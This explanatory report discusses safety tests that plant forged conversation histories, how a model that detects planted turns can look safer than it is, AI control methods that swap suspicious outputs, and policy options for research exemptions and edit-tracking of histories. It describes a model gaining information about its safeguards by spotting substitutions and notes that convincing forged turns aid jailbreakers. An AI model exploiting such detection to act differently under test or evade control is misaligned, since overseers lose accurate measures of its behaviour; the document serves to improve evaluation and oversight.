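Researchers build false histories to see how a model behaves in situations that rarely arise naturally. In one kind of test, the history shows the model already carrying out a seriously harmful plan, and the researchers check whether it continues. If the model detects that the earlier messages aren't its own, it may stop for that reason, which would make it look safer than it is.

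Wang and colleagues found signs of this problem. After a test of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that it hadn't written the earlier messages. The researchers couldn't rule out that the harmful content caused some of these denials, because they had no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 behaving as badly for comparison.

The error could be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model would continue the harmful plan in 20% of cases when it failed to recognise the history as planted, and never when it succeeded. If it recognised 88% of the histories, the test would measure a rate of 2.4% (0.12 × 20%) instead of 20%.

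The same ability could interfere with AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers. Some control methods replace a suspicious output with a safer one. A model that detected the replacement would gain information about the safeguards around it.

Wang and colleagues recommend that developers measure this ability before they release a model, and that researchers make inserted text more realistic in important tests. But a method for writing more convincing forged turns would also be useful to jailbreakers.

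API restrictions prevent outside researchers from running some tests. They can still invent earlier turns for the newest Claude models, but they can't prefill a reply or write in the hidden reasoning. They can run all these tests on open-weight models, but the results may not apply to the closed models that most people use. The companies can presumably run the tests on their own closed models, so outsiders are less able to check the companies' results.

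### Exemptions for vetted users

A provider could let approved researchers do what it forbids everyone else to do. Anthropic already makes broadly similar exceptions. It lets researchers apply to keep using Claude Opus 4.1, which it retired for other customers in August 2026. It offers Claude Mythos 5.1 only to participants in its Project Glasswing. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify itself before it can see summaries of its newest models' reasoning.

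Anthropic's help article on preserved thinking lists no research exemption. The exemption for older accounts on four models depends only on when the customer signed up, so it covers a distiller who signed up in August 2026 but not a university that signed up in September.

An exemption for researchers could be fairly narrow and still be useful. They mostly need to prefill replies and insert text, and an invented turn has no genuine reasoning to decrypt. The provider could therefore allow those edits but still refuse to decrypt reasoning from an edited conversation, which would keep its protection against distillation. It could also log the edits and limit the exemption to one project.

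A research exemption would probably attract the same fraud as Anthropic's existing programmes for education and security research. Strict vetting would reduce that risk but favour large institutions over independent researchers, who may have no employer to vouch for them.

### Free editing or append-only histories

The best argument for letting developers edit conversation histories freely is that they know what the model's context should contain. They sometimes need to remove a password or correct a wrong tool result, and adding a later message can't fully replace either edit. Free editing also lets customers change providers easily. And restrictions on closed models don't stop an attacker from switching to an open-weight model, though this argument is weaker where the closed model is much more capable.

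Append-only histories take less computation to process and are easier to check. They also make any remaining edit stronger evidence of abuse, because fewer edits are innocent. In the earlier invented example, 50 of 50,000 edited conversations were abusive. If better tools replaced 90% of the innocent edits, about 5,000 edited conversations would remain, and the abusive share would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. Features such as reminders that last for one turn therefore have some security value, even if they weren't designed for it.

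A sensible default would be to add to the history where possible and allow declared edits otherwise. The provider then has to decide how to respond to an edit, and different responses cause trouble for different people.

| Honest edit | Provider rejects it | Provider labels the changed turn | Provider only records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected typo | The user must send a correction | The model may doubt a correct sentence | No visible effect |
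| Removed password | The password stays, or the chat ends | Works if the label doesn't reveal the password | The log may keep the password |
| Rewritten scene in a story | The writer must paste it in again | Probably little effect | No visible effect |
| Planted turn in a safety test | The test is impossible | The model learns that the turn is planted | The test works |

Recording edits interferes least with honest work, but it can't prevent the first harmful answer. Rejecting edits prevents the most abuse, but it would also block every use in the table. For ordinary text, a provider could record edits and check the content for harm, adding labels only when the subject is dangerous. It could switch the labels off for vetted researchers, and when a user removes a password, the log could store a salted hash instead. Rejection makes most sense for edits that could expose encrypted reasoning,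 because honest users can usually continue without that reasoning.
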